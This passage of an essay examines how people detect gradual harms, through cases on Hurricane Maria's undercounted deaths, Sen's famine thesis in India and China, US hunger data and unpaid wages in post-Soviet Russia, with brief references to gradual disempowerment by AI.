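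Maria supports the rejoinder in one respect, since bereaved families knew of deaths that the official count missed. But each family knew only about its own dead, and it took undertakers, reporters and researchers to show that thousands had died.

### Why the count stopped at 64

Puerto Rico attributed a death to the hurricane only after a forensic office in San Juan, the capital, reviewed it. The count could include indirect deaths, such as heart attacks brought on by the storm, but few of those bodies reached San Juan. Roads were blocked, and the doctor who signed the death certificate often decided whether to send the body.

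Pilar Guzmán Ríos, who lived on a mountaintop in Corozal, needed a breathing machine at night and refrigerated insulin for her diabetes. Without power she grew weak, her lips turned blue and she could no longer hold cutlery. Her family called repeatedly for an ambulance that never arrived. Her doctor could hardly reach the house, so he certified a natural death from cardiac arrest without seeing her body. He told CNN (2017) that he also wanted to spare the family a wait of days or weeks before the burial. Her relatives did not know that they might have received up to 6,000 dollars in federal funeral aid if the government had counted her death.

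Other doctors had different reasons for leaving the storm off death certificates. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* (2018), the study behind the figure of 2,975, found that most physicians had no formal training in completing the certificates. Some thought it too subjective to blame a hurricane for a death, or worried about legal liability. *Dozens of Uncounted Deaths From Hurricane María Emerge in Puerto Rico* (Sosa Pascual and Wiscovitch, 2017) reported that only three of the certificates the CDC had analysed by November 2017 contained the word "hurricane".

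The extra deaths also looked like ordinary ones. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) compared deaths from mid-September 2017 to the end of March 2018 with those in the same months a year earlier. Deaths rose from 16,860 to 18,510, but the share of people aged 65 or over barely changed, at about 76 per cent, and the share of deaths from natural causes went from 88 to 89 per cent. A clerk reading the certificates one at a time would have seen old people dying of heart disease, diabetes and Alzheimer's, as in any other winter.

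Salvador Rosa Montañez was one of the uncounted. He had Parkinson's disease and needed liquefied food, which his family had to grind by hand because they had no electricity. He had a stroke and died in an overcrowded hospital that could not treat him properly or transfer him. On 3 October his son Mario watched a press conference at which President Donald Trump cited the official toll, then 16. Mario told the reporters he was offended because his father was not counted. He knew from his father's death that the toll was too low, but he could not tell whether it had missed one death or thousands.

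Officials expected bereaved families to prove that deaths had been missed. CNN reported in November that Héctor Pesquera, the secretary of public safety, had invited relatives with evidence of an uncounted death to send it in. The deputy director of the forensic office dismissed the accounts of families and funeral homes as "rumors". Pesquera denied any political interference and said he would rather include too many deaths than too few. He may have meant it, since the rules for certifying deaths could have kept the toll low even if no one was trying to hide deaths.

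### Undertakers, reporters and 3,299 households

Funeral directors noticed first, because they see the dead of many families. Within three weeks of the storm, directors in two mountain towns told BuzzFeed News that they had received far more bodies than the government had counted there. A funeral home owner in Utuado, one of those towns, had twice her usual number of burials and had seen nothing like it in 19 years.

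Reporters then combined what such people knew. Sosa Pascual and Wiscovitch, of Puerto Rico's Center for Investigative Journalism, identified 47 uncounted deaths by interviewing mayors, security officials and relatives and reading death certificates. They had managed to visit only seven municipalities. CNN called nearly every funeral home on the island, and about half, 112, gave figures. Their directors attributed 499 deaths in the first month to the storm and its aftermath. The official toll at the time was 55. The directors were not pathologists, and their judgements were subjective. Quartz, the Center for Investigative Journalism and the Associated Press (2018) later identified 487 victims with the help of an online survey of relatives.

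Lists of names depend on who answers the phone. Comparing total deaths with the number in a normal year avoids that problem, and it doesn't require researchers to decide what caused each death. Once their computers worked again, staff at the island's death registry saw far more than the usual 75 deaths a day, but hardly any of the certificates mentioned the hurricane.

In November the government released figures showing a 43 per cent rise in daily deaths over the ten days after the storm. Governor Ricardo Rosselló replied that the number of deaths always varies. At the usual 75 deaths a day, about 750 people die in ten days, and chance would rarely change that total by more than about 55. The 43 per cent rise meant more than 300 extra deaths.

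Democracy Now! (2017) reported that by December the Center for Investigative Journalism had found at least 985 extra deaths in 40 days. The New York Times' *Official Toll in Puerto Rico* (2017) put the number at 1,052. Rosselló ordered a recount, and in the same month his government stopped sharing mortality data with the public.

The government refused a Harvard-led team's request for the data, so the team collected its own. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. In January and February 2018, interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households and asked one adult in each about births, moves and deaths in the household during 2017. Between the hurricane and 31 December, the households went without electricity for 84 days on average, and 38 of their 9,522 members died. Relatives blamed about a third of these deaths on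 delayed or interrupted medical care.

The 38 deaths implied an annual death rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people, 62 per cent higher than in the same months of 2016. Scaled up to the whole island, the difference was 4,645 extra deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 793 to 8,498. The interval is so wide because the sample contained so few deaths. At the 2016 rate, about 23 people in the sample would have died, so only 15 deaths were extra, and chance could easily have made the total 12 higher or lower. Each person in the sample represented roughly 320 islanders, so an error of 12 deaths becomes almost 4,000 when scaled up to the island.

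The survey also missed the deaths of people who had lived alone, since nobody was left to report them. When Kishore and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimate rose to 5,740.

The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours small government, called the survey "little better than an opinion poll" and objected to extrapolating 4,645 deaths from 15. Every sample survey extrapolates in this way, and the confidence interval shows how far off the result could be. Some news reports mistakenly treated 4,645 as a count, but even the bottom of the interval was twelve times the official toll. The survey appeared on 29 May 2018. A photograph in Weather Underground's *Reviewing the Disparate Death Toll Estimates for Maria* (2018) shows shoes displayed in memory of the dead in front of the Capitol in San Juan three days later.

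### The estimate that the government adopted

Rosselló had meanwhile commissioned George Washington University to study the registry's complete records. The researchers used deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane, adjusting for age, sex, season and the wealth of each municipality. They also allowed for emigration, because the island lost about 8 per cent of its population in five months. They predicted 13,633 deaths from September 2017 to February 2018. The registry recorded 16,608, which was 2,975 (22 per cent) more than predicted. The confidence interval, 2,658 to 3,290, was far narrower than the survey's because the study used thousands of deaths instead of the survey's 38.

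The Cato Institute argued that the true toll was about 1,100, and complained that the university had publicised the larger of two estimates, which allowed for emigration. Cowan and colleagues compared the raw totals and found only 1,650 more deaths than a year earlier. But emigration left fewer people on the island who could die there, so a raw comparison understates the storm's effect. The size of the understatement depends on who left, and Kishore and colleagues found that the emigrants were mostly young. Cowan and colleagues cite a review of all the estimates that put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 after allowing for emigration.

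The lower figures in the press mostly covered a shorter period. The *Times* counted 1,052 extra deaths in 42 days, and George Washington University found 1,271 for September and October. For September to December, the university found 2,098, which is less than half the survey's central estimate but well inside its confidence interval.

The government took eleven months to correct the official toll, raising it to 2,975 on 28 August 2018. By then the period of excess deaths that the university had studied was over. Deaths in the poorest municipalities had still been about 50 per cent above normal in February. The recount led to some reforms, and *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* reports that doctors must now train in certifying hurricane deaths. By March 2019, according to GAO's *Disaster Response* (2019), the federal government had approved 855 of 2,403 applications for help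 with funerals after Maria. But the grid was as vulnerable as before, and Rosselló conceded that another hurricane of that size would do much the same damage.

Bereaved families had limited political influence. Residents of Puerto Rico elect their governor but cannot vote in presidential elections. In September 2018, Trump dismissed the new toll as a Democratic plot. In the summer of 2019, mass protests forced Governor Rosselló to resign after journalists published private messages in which his circle insulted opponents and joked about corpses. Anger over the hurricane deaths was one of several causes of the protests.

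### How long it takes to notice more deaths

Families in Puerto Rico recognised a hurricane death by how the person had died. Few could have noticed a rise in the number of deaths among people they knew, because someone who knew 600 people on the island would, on average, have lost only about 0.5 more acquaintances than usual in those six months.

A slow decline might have no event like a storm to mark its start. People would then have to notice that more of those they knew were dying, and how soon they could do so depends on how many people they know. Most of us can't say how many that is, so McCormick, Salganik and Zheng (2010), in *How Many People Do You Know?*, estimated it indirectly from a survey of 1,370 American adults. If a woman knows three of the 3.6 million Americans who gave birth last year, she probably knows about the same proportion of all 300 million Americans, which is 250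 people. The researchers used first names instead of births, because people nearly always know an acquaintance's first name, and corrected for some names being more common among the old or the young.

They estimated an average of 611 acquaintances and a median of 472. Two people counted as acquainted if they knew each other by sight or name, could get in touch, and had been in contact within the past two years. An earlier analysis of the same survey, Zheng, Salganik and Gelman's *How Many People Do You Know in Prison?* (2006), gave an average of 750, and other methods give fewer than 300, so the figure of 600 is rough.

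About 0.9 per cent of people die each year in Puerto Rico and in the United States as a whole, so someone with 600 acquaintances loses L = 5.4 of them in an ordinary year. Suppose mortality suddenly rises by a fraction r (0.1 for a 10 per cent rise), and the person compares the n years before the rise with the n years after.

If deaths occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. Its variance, a measure of how much the number fluctuates by chance, equals its average. The person expects nL deaths before the rise and nL(1 + r) after it, a difference of nLr. The variances of the two periods add up to nL(2 + r), and the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of that sum. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it reaches two standard deviations:

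nLr = 2√(nL(2 + r))

Squaring both sides and dividing by nL gives nLr² = 4(2 + r), and therefore:

**n = 4(2 + r) / (Lr²)**

Small rises are very hard to notice because the formula divides by r². A 10 per cent rise is a tenth as large as a doubling but takes about 70 times as long to detect.

| People whose deaths are counted | Deaths in an ordinary year | Time to notice a 10% rise | Time to notice a 22% rise, as after Maria | Time to notice a doubling |
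|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 close relations | 0.18 | about 4,700 years | about 1,000 years | 67 years |
| 600 acquaintances | 5.4 | 156 years | 34 years | 2.2 years |
| A town of 100,000 | 900 | 11 months | 2.5 months | 5 days |

Nobody could detect a 10 per cent rise in mortality from the deaths of people they know, even with a perfect memory and a very long life. The increase in midlife deaths among white Americans between 1999 and 2013 was about that size. Most people would notice a doubling among their acquaintances within a few years, though not among their close relations alone.

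*Tracking the reach of COVID-19 kin loss with a bereavement multiplier* (Verdery, Smith-Greenaway and colleagues, 2020) directly estimates how many close relatives each COVID-19 death would bereave, using simulated family trees of White and Black Americans. On average, each death would leave 8.9 people without a grandparent, parent, sibling, spouse or child. Almost half of them would be grandchildren, and only about one in fourteen would have lost a spouse or child.

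If Puerto Rican families are similar, the 2,975 deaths after Maria bereaved roughly 27,000 close relatives (about nine per death), less than 1 per cent of the island's population. The same ratio implies that in normal times a person loses a close relative about once every 12 years. Two such losses in one year would be terrible, but a person could infer almost nothing from them about whether the country's death rate had changed.

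Pooling shortens the wait because it increases L. A funeral home that normally buries 15 people a month would notice a doubling in less than a month, which is why the owner in Utuado could be so sure. Detecting a 22 per cent rise within six months requires counting the deaths among roughly 40,000 people. Puerto Rico's 78 municipalities average about 43,000 residents each, so the formula suggests that the rise should have been clear in some and hard to tell from chance fluctuations in others. George Washington University found a statistically significant rise in about 40 per cent of them. This is only a rough check, because the university used a somewhat different comparison and the storm hit some places harder than others.

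### Clusters, ageing friends and deaths at unusual ages

The times in the table are too short because they assume that people hear of every death among their acquaintances and remember them all for years. They also assume a sudden rise in mortality. If mortality rises gradually, the "before" years already include part of the increase, which weakens the contrast.

Friends also grow older, and from middle age onwards their yearly risk of dying rises by nearly a tenth with each birthday. A 10 per cent rise in mortality therefore looks much like having friends who are a year older. Gelman and Auerbach found the same problem in national death rates, but could correct for it because they had the ages of millions of people. Someone of 60 who goes to more funerals than at 50 will attribute the increase to age, usually correctly.

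False alarms are another difficulty. Even if mortality stays the same, about 2 per cent of people will by chance see deaths among their acquaintances rise by two standard deviations. Among 258 million American adults, that is nearly six million people who would have reason to think mortality had risen when it hadn't. If mortality does rise, only about half of people will see a two-standard-deviation difference within the time the formula gives. In any year, then, some voters would tell a politician that more of their friends were dying, and others would say that they weren't.

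Clustered deaths can delay recognition or speed it up. A bus crash or a bad influenza winter may kill several people from the same circle at once, so the number of deaths varies more than a Poisson distribution predicts. If the variance were three times the average, all the recognition times in the table would triple.

But deaths may be concentrated in one part of society, and people's acquaintances certainly are. Americans in the survey knew one man in prison on average. If people had mixed at random, the variance in the number they knew would also have been about one, but it was eight, because some people were much more likely than others to know prisoners. Suppose a 10 per cent rise in deaths fell entirely on one-tenth of the population, which had previously died at the same rate as everyone else. Mortality in that tenth would double. People whose acquaintances all belonged to it would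 notice in about two years, but people who knew nobody in it would see no change. Those who noticed would then have to convince the other nine-tenths, who had seen nothing wrong themselves.

Deaths at unusual ages are much easier to notice. Suppose someone knows 100 people in their twenties, and about one in 1,000 people that age dies each year. The chance of losing two or more of them in an ordinary year is about one in 200, so two such deaths would alarm almost anybody. Deaths from an unusual cause can also stand out, as those from AIDS did. Most of the people who died after Maria were old and had common illnesses. Without the blackout, their families would have had little reason to suspect that anything but age or illness had killed them.

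## India and China: famine that forces action and chronic hunger that does not

After Hurricane Maria, Puerto Rican families could compare their lives with life before the storm. People in a famine can make a similar comparison, because they are eating far less than they did a year earlier. People with chronic hunger, who eat too little year after year, have no better time to compare with. The economist Amartya Sen has long argued that democracies are good at preventing famine but much less good at ending chronic hunger. His main evidence comes from India and China.

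### Sen's claim about famine

Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, wrote that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. The famines he listed took place under dictators, one-party states or foreign rule. He counted Ireland as a case of foreign rule, although the Parliament in London knew about the famine there.

Rulers do not starve in a famine, so they need some other reason to prevent one. In a democracy, a government that lets people starve can lose the next election, and the opposition will remind voters of the deaths. Newspapers can also alert the government that a district is going hungry while there is still time to help. Sen thinks this help is fairly easy to organise. Most famine victims are poor people who have lost their income, so a government can save them by paying them wages on public works so that they can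 buy food.

The critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* made much the same argument by asking what would stop a politician from campaigning on starvation, and India's history supports it. In the 1880s the British drew up relief procedures there called the Famine Codes. Officials offered paid labour to anyone fit to work, so they did not have to judge who was really hungry, and they could tell that hunger was spreading when crowds suddenly appeared at the work sites. But the British did not always follow the Codes. In 1943 a famine in Bengal killed between 1.5 and 3 million people. The governor told the viceroy that he had not declared a famine because he would then have had to provide the relief.

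Independent India kept the procedures, and its governments had a stronger motive to use them. In the interview *Amartya Sen on China and India* (2013), Sen said that famine was "instantly politicised" in India because people associated it with British rule. Three droughts in a row cut the cereal harvest in the western state of Maharashtra from 124 kilograms per person in 1967–68 to 49 in 1972–73. At the peak of the crisis, about five million people, nearly a tenth of the state's population, were working on relief projects, and the rural death rate showed no clear rise.

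### How China's famine lasted three years

In 1958 China's leader, Mao Zedong, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise rapidly. Officials merged farms into giant communes, replaced family kitchens with mess halls, and sent millions of farm workers to build dams and make steel. The grain harvest that year was decent, at about 200 million tonnes. But local officials competed to report record yields, and some had farmers move the crop from several fields into one to impress visitors. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes.

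The state used reports like these to decide how much grain to take. Its net procurement rose from about 16 per cent of the harvest in 1956–57 to 28 per cent in 1959. By then the harvest per person had fallen by 17 per cent, so the grain left in the countryside fell by almost 30 per cent per person. When villages could not meet their quotas, Mao concluded that farmers were hiding grain, and officials searched homes and beat people to find it. In 1959 China exported 4.2 million tonnes more cereal than it imported, enough to feed about 20 million people for a year at 200 kilograms each.

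Tens of millions of villagers knew that they were starving. They ate bark, leaves and clay. In Anhui, the worst-hit province, the official death rate rose from 9 per 1,000 people in 1957 to 69 in 1960. At those rates, someone with 600 acquaintances would have lost five or six of them in 1957 and about 40 in 1960, so people there could tell without statistics that more people were dying.

In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had seen hungry villages himself, wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward. Mao dismissed him, and the party then persecuted more than three million people as "right opportunists". In Xinyang, a prefecture where about a million people died, officials blocked the roads and held back some 12,000 letters asking for help. People starving in one province could not find out how many others were starving elsewhere. Even China's leaders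 believed in 1959–60 that they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did.

They began to change course in November 1960, after investigators reported on Xinyang, and let farmers cultivate private plots again. China imported 5.8 million tonnes of grain in 1961, up from 66,000 the year before, and by 1962 the death rate was back to normal. Mao conceded that year that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below", although he meant franker discussion under the Communist Party, not competitive elections.

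Many of the farmers who went hungry had a good idea of the cause. Early in 1962 the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, told a conference of officials that people in Hunan blamed the disaster three parts on nature and seven parts on human error. There had been droughts and floods, so the government could plausibly blame the weather, and it did so for years. The farmers had no way to pool what they knew across provinces or to make the government change its policies.

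Demographers in the 1980s estimated between 16.5 and 29.5 million extra deaths. Some later estimates are higher, including 36 million by the journalist Yang Jisheng and at least 45 million by the historian Frank Dikötter. The estimates differ partly because officials left many deaths unregistered, and partly because researchers disagree about how many people would have died in normal years.

### More deaths in India every eight years

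Sen thinks India did better than China at preventing famine but worse at preventing ordinary deaths. He and the economist Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in 1986, which were 12 per 1,000 people in India and 7 in China. India had 781 million people, so about 3.9 million fewer of them would have died that year at China's death rate. At that rate, the difference over eight years comes to 31 million deaths, more than the highest estimate of the Chinese famine's toll available to them. By Dikötter's higher estimate, it would take nearly twelve years to match the famine's toll.

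These figures cover deaths from every cause, and many of the extra deaths in India came from dirty water or a lack of clinics as well as from poor food. China made its progress without feeding people much more. It produced about 300 kilograms of grain per person in the late 1970s, the same as in the mid-1950s, but life expectancy rose from the low 40s to the high 60s over roughly that period. The government trained village health workers, controlled infectious diseases and rationed food, although no voters had forced it to.

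Voters also could not stop the government from withdrawing some of this support. When China introduced market reforms in 1979, cooperative health insurance in the villages began to collapse. The share of rural production brigades offering it fell from 90 per cent in 1977 to about 34 per cent in 1985. According to *Amartya Sen on China and India*, efforts to restore coverage were not fully under way until 2004. The government took about three years to reverse policies that were causing mass starvation, but 25 years to correct this mistake, which harmed people slowly.

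### Why steady hunger is hard to see

Our World in Data (2013) defines a famine as an acute episode of extreme hunger that causes extra deaths. People mainly notice the change, but India's extra deaths in the 1980s occurred while mortality was falling, as it had been for decades. A villager had probably lost fewer siblings than his father had, and he would have needed to know China's death rate to see that anything was wrong.

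Chronic hunger also seldom kills in a way that looks like starvation. An underfed child catches measles or diarrhoea and dies of that. More often the child survives but grows up short, which attracts no attention in a village where many children are short. Researchers for India's National Family Health Survey of 2019–21 had to measure hundreds of thousands of children and compare them with an international standard to find that 35.5 per cent of children under five were too short for their age.

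Journalists have the same difficulty with chronic hunger. In *Beyond the Bubble*, published in The Caravan, a reporter describes visiting the Sahariya, a poor tribal community in central and north-western India, in 2002. A handful of starvation deaths made the authorities act quickly, but over the following years the reporter found that persistent malnutrition in the same area never made an interesting enough story. *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003) reported that about 350 million of India's one billion people went to bed hungry every night.

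Hunger alone did not force a correction in India, even though the 350 million people who were hungry could vote and did. A government can stop a famine within months by opening work sites and shipping grain, and voters can see whether it has done so. Ending chronic hunger takes years of work on wages, sanitation, schooling and health care, and a politician who starts that work may be out of office before it shows results. Every party can promise to end hunger, and voters find it hard to tell which of them has reduced it.

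In the gradual decline under AI that Kulveit and colleagues expect, food might become only slightly worse or more expensive each year. People's situation would then resemble India's chronic hunger more than China's famine, and the success of democracies against famine would be much less reassuring.

### Bihar, Malawi and the meaning of famine

Sen's critics have looked for democracies that had a famine anyway. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) examines the poor Indian state of Bihar, where drought cut the 1966–67 grain harvest to about half its normal size. Despite huge imports, mostly American food aid, the grain available per person fell by around 30 per cent. In some areas, people's daily intake dropped from 2,200 kilocalories to nearly 1,200, less than the Minnesota volunteers ate.

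Bihar's government was slow to act. Conditions met the official test for declaring a famine by late February 1967 at the latest, but the government did not declare one until 20 April, two months before the monsoon would make relief work very difficult. One reason for the delay was a general election in February, since governments are reluctant to announce a famine just before a vote. Most survey respondents said life had been hardest between November and January, before large-scale relief began.

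Elections can therefore give a government a reason to hide hunger as well as to relieve it. But the governing Congress party lost its majority in Bihar in that election, and the coalition that replaced it declared the famine. Food was only one of the issues, so the result is modest evidence for Sen's claim that voters punish governments that allow famine. The defeat also came too late to prevent the worst months.

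Nobody knows how many people died. Registered deaths in Bihar were a third higher in 1967 than in 1968, but a separate official sampling scheme shows no noticeable increase. Across India, people alleged 2,353 deaths from starvation during the drought. The government at one point admitted 217 of them, then said those people had killed themselves by "voluntary starvation". The allegations still put pressure on the government to send more relief, which is part of what Sen expects a free press and an opposition to do.

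Malawi, a more recent hard case, had held multiparty elections since 1994 and had independent newspapers. After a poor maize harvest in 2001, officials expected cassava and sweet potatoes to make up the shortage, but their figures for those crops were far too high. The government had also sold nearly all its grain reserve. Maize prices rose several-fold, and President Bakili Muluzi declared a state of disaster only at the end of February 2002, when people were already dying. Estimates of deaths range from several hundred to about 3,000.

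Officials in a democracy had thus trusted an inflated crop estimate, much as China's had. The consequences were terrible but far less severe. *The Ripple that Drowns?* (Ó Gráda, 2007) mentions southern Africa in 2002 as an example of how public action, markets and food aid now tend to limit deaths after a crop failure. Foreign donors provided much of that aid, so Malawi's voters and newspapers do not deserve all the credit.

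Whether Bihar and Malawi refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine "substantial". His use of "democracy" is loose too. The blog post *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe counted as a democracy for the theory's purposes because its newspapers would still have reported a famine, even though officials harassed its journalists. Many people would disagree. A defender of Sen can dismiss almost any counterexample by saying that the famine was too small or the country not democratic enough.

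His claim is more useful when read as a matter of degree. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared Indian states and found that governments responded more generously to disasters where newspapers had more readers and politicians were more accountable to voters. This is good evidence for the mechanism, and it does not depend on any definition of famine.

### More illness reported in the healthier state

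In a 2002 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Sen questioned an assumption behind the cases so far, that people know when something is wrong with them. He compared Bihar with Kerala, a southern state with good schools and clinics. People in Kerala lived to about 74 on average, far longer than people in Bihar, yet Kerala had the highest rate of self-reported illness in India and Bihar the lowest. Sen argued that people who grow up with a lot of disease and few doctors may see treatable symptoms as a normal part of life.

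People in Kerala still report more illness than people in Bihar, even though they live longer. Throughout 2025, India's statistics ministry, MoSPI, ran a national health survey that asked people whether they had been ill in the previous 15 days. According to Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people*, 39.7 per cent said they had in Kerala and 9.9 per cent in Bihar. Life expectancy in 2019–23 was 75.1 years in Kerala and, according to Deccan Herald's *Indian women live 4 yrs longer than men*, 69.3 in Bihar.

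Kerala's older population accounts for only part of the difference. South First's *Kerala’s healthcare paradox* (2026) reports that 17 per cent of Keralites aged 15 to 29 said they had been ill, compared with 4.5 per cent of Indians that age. People in Kerala are also more likely to have seen a doctor and learned that they have diabetes or high blood pressure.

Sen's explanation fits comparisons between rich and poor Indians less well. If deprivation makes people overlook illness, the poor should report less of it. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* and found that poorer people were more likely to report illness and poor health. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* cites other Indian research that found no effect of income. Perhaps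 people judge their health against that of their neighbours and the care available nearby. A poor woman might then notice that she is sicker than a richer neighbour, while both of them put up with symptoms for which someone in Kerala would go to a clinic.

Researchers can also check self-reports against medical tests. Onur and Velamuri (2018) did this for high blood pressure and lung disease in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, and found that people substantially under-reported both. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so people who don't report it are usually not ignoring something they feel. Lung disease fits Sen's point better, because it often makes people cough and struggle for breath.

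A man in Bihar who has been short of breath for years may tell an interviewer that he has not been ill, because most men his age get breathless and he has never met one who was cured. Habituation has dampened the warning without any tranquilliser or chatbot. He still feels breathless but doesn't conclude that something is wrong and could be put right, so he has little reason to see a doctor or blame a minister. A government that relied only on complaints of illness would send its doctors to Kerala rather than Bihar, because people in Kerala report more illness even though they are healthier.

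Acute hunger is probably much harder to get used to than chronic hunger. The Minnesota volunteers never got used to it, but unlike people who have never eaten enough, they had eaten well all their lives and knew what they were missing.

### Counting the hungry by asking them

Governments and international agencies therefore have to measure chronic hunger. The older method, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) still uses, starts from a country's total food supply. Statisticians estimate how unequally people share it, then calculate how many get too little energy. Since 2014 the FAO has also had interviewers ask people eight questions about the past year, from whether they worried about having enough to eat to whether they went a whole day without eating.

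The United States had begun a similar survey in 1995. Every year, the Census Bureau asked a large sample of households up to 18 questions for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The USDA counted a household as food insecure if at least three of its answers indicated a problem. The questions specified a lack of money, to exclude people who had skipped meals to lose weight. Many were about specific events rather than health or hunger in general. This avoids part of the problem in Bihar, because someone used to missing meals can still remember missing one.

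In September 2025, USDA (2025) announced that it would end the annual report based on this survey, calling it "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous". It also said that food insecurity had remained "virtually unchanged" while spending on food stamps (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) rose by more than 87 per cent between 2019 and 2023. "Virtually unchanged" is fair only over decades, during which the rate had mostly stayed between 10 and 15 per cent. Quality Assurance & Food Safety's *USDA Terminates Annual Household Food Security Report* notes that it had recently risen from 10.2 per cent of households in 2021 to 13.5 per cent in 2023. The last report, published in December 2025, put the rate at 13.7 per cent for 2024, which CSIS's *The Last U.S. Hunger Data* describes as the highest in nearly a decade.

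The decision came two months after President Trump signed a law that expanded SNAP's work requirements and made states pay more of its costs. By July 2026, 4.7 million people, about 11 per cent of participants, had lost their benefits (Douglas, 2026, *Analysis-Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder*). Experts cited in PBS News' *More than 1.2 million children have lost SNAP benefits since last July* (2026) think it unlikely that fewer people needed help.

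A rise in food insecurity from 13.7 to 15 per cent would affect about one more household in every 77, so a family that had started to skip meals could hardly tell from its own street how many others were doing the same.

A USDA spokesperson told Douglas that federal agencies and some states still collect data on hunger through other surveys, but economists she interviewed said none of these is really comparable. Matthew Rabbitt, who led the department's last three reports, was especially concerned about children. "We're no longer monitoring child food insecurity in the U.S.," he said.

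In March 2026 Maine became the first state to pass a law to run its own annual survey, and its governor's office expects to publish a report by early 2027. Democrats in Congress have introduced bills to restore the national survey. Bread for the World's *The Case for Restoring Household Food Security Data* (2026) also called for this in September, when the report normally appeared. Even if Congress agrees, it will be hard to work out how hunger changed in the first year of the cuts.

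Campaigners are meanwhile publishing their own figures. *Hunger In America Is (???)* (Houston, 2026) describes a press conference on 18 November at which Joel Berg, head of the charity Hunger Free America, held up a chart showing a dramatic rise in food insecurity since 2024. He may well be right, given food prices and the number of people who have lost SNAP. But his organisation campaigns for food aid, so officials who called the government's own survey politicised will find his chart even easier to dismiss.

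## Unpaid wages in Russia and missing jobs in the United States: finding who is to blame

In an industrial economy, most people who run short of food run short of money first. A missing wage is therefore an earlier warning than hunger, as long as people can work out why they weren't paid. In the 1990s tens of millions of Russians worked for months without pay, and few of them protested. In 2025 and 2026 American employers hired fewer young people for many office jobs, and economists disagree about whether AI is the reason.

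### Work without wages

Late pay became common in Russia after the Soviet economy broke up. Javeline (2003) reports in *Protest and the Politics of Blame* that, at the worst point, employers owed about 10 billion dollars and the delays had affected about 70 per cent of the workforce. In late 1998, workers with overdue wages were owed nearly five months' pay on average.

Few of them protested. RFE/RL's *Why Don't Russians Rebel?* (1999) describes US Information Agency polling in which 7 per cent of Russians said they had joined a political rally or demonstration and 4 per cent said they had gone on strike. The number willing to do either seemed to be falling.

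The political scientist Debra Javeline thought that many unpaid Russians didn't protest because they didn't know whom to blame. The government failed to pay firms for what it bought, so the firms could not pay their workers or their taxes. Without those taxes, the government could not pay the firms or its own teachers and doctors. A machinist knew who owed him his wages, but not who had caused the debt or could settle it. He could reasonably blame his manager, the local authorities, the finance ministry, President Boris Yeltsin or foreign lenders.

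Javeline tested this idea with a nationwide survey of 2,026 adults in 1998, sponsored by the US Information Agency. *The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (Javeline, 2003) reports that people who blamed a specific culprit, or named someone who could solve the problem, had protested more than the majority of Russians, who blamed nobody in particular.

Her explanation is that vague blame makes protest harder and riskier. Before joining a protest, people consider whether it might work and whether anyone will punish them for it. Both depend on the target. A ministry may have the money to pay but punish protesters later, while a factory manager may be sympathetic but have no money. Someone who doesn't know whom to blame has to find out about every possible target, and risks protesting against the wrong one.

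Protest organisers made the most difference to people who had no clear culprit in mind, especially if the organisers could supply one. According to Javeline, protest depends on whether people *see* a grievance as simple, even if it is complicated. That is encouraging for the politician who campaigns on hunger, because voters don't need to understand the economy before they act. But a movement can also grow quickly around the wrong culprit.

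### Potatoes, unions and other reasons to stay at home

Javeline doubted two explanations that observers gave for why unpaid Russians protested so little. The first was that they were too poor to protest, because they relied on their employers for housing, child care and medical treatment and could not risk losing their jobs. But a worker who didn't depend on his employer could leave for another job instead of protesting. The second was that they were not really poor, because the shadow economy was worth between a quarter and a half of Russia's GDP. But a worker with a second income would still want the money he was owed.

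Barter and garden plots are part of the second explanation. Firms without cash paid each other, and sometimes their workers, in goods, while families grew most of the country's potatoes on small plots. In 1999 about 35 per cent of Russians had money incomes below the official subsistence minimum, but those incomes don't include what people grew.

People with a cellar full of potatoes may be more willing to wait for unpaid wages, though Javeline is right that the food is no reason to forgive the debt. RFE/RL reports that Russians were far more likely to protest if they felt desperate, had gone unpaid for a long time and had no other support. Home-grown food probably did stop some people from protesting, by keeping them from going hungry.

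Weak unions are a better explanation, which partly overlaps with Javeline's. A union in the workplace more than doubled the chance that people there would strike or protest. But the official unions relied on the federal government to keep their property and privileges, so they had good reason not to blame it. They organised national protests in March 1997 and April 1998 under slogans that named no one responsible, such as "For Work, Pay and Social Guarantees". Some marchers brought their own placards calling on Yeltsin to resign.

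The US Information Agency's report emphasised hopelessness, as most Russians did not think protest would do any good. Javeline replied that nearly all Russians felt this way, including many who protested, so hopelessness could not explain why some protested and others did not. Teachers kept striking even though, unlike miners and air traffic controllers, they could not cause enough disruption to win concessions. The Moscow Times' *Strikes Rare in Labor Transition* reports that almost 96 per cent of Russian strikes in 1995 were in education.

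The survey cannot show how much blaming a specific culprit led people to protest. People hear speeches at rallies about who is at fault, and Javeline's data suggest that protesting made people more likely to name a culprit. People with a great deal of interest in politics were also almost eight times as likely to protest as people with none, and they probably already had firmer opinions about who was to blame. Blame and protest clearly went together, but unions, desperation and an interest in politics account for some of the link.

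Unpaid Russians could see without a survey that their workmates and neighbours were unpaid too. Late payment spread within towns, including to firms that were apparently doing well, and local people seem to have come to accept it as a normal way to run a business. Seeing how widespread the problem was may have worked against unpaid workers, by leading some to conclude that nobody in particular was to blame.

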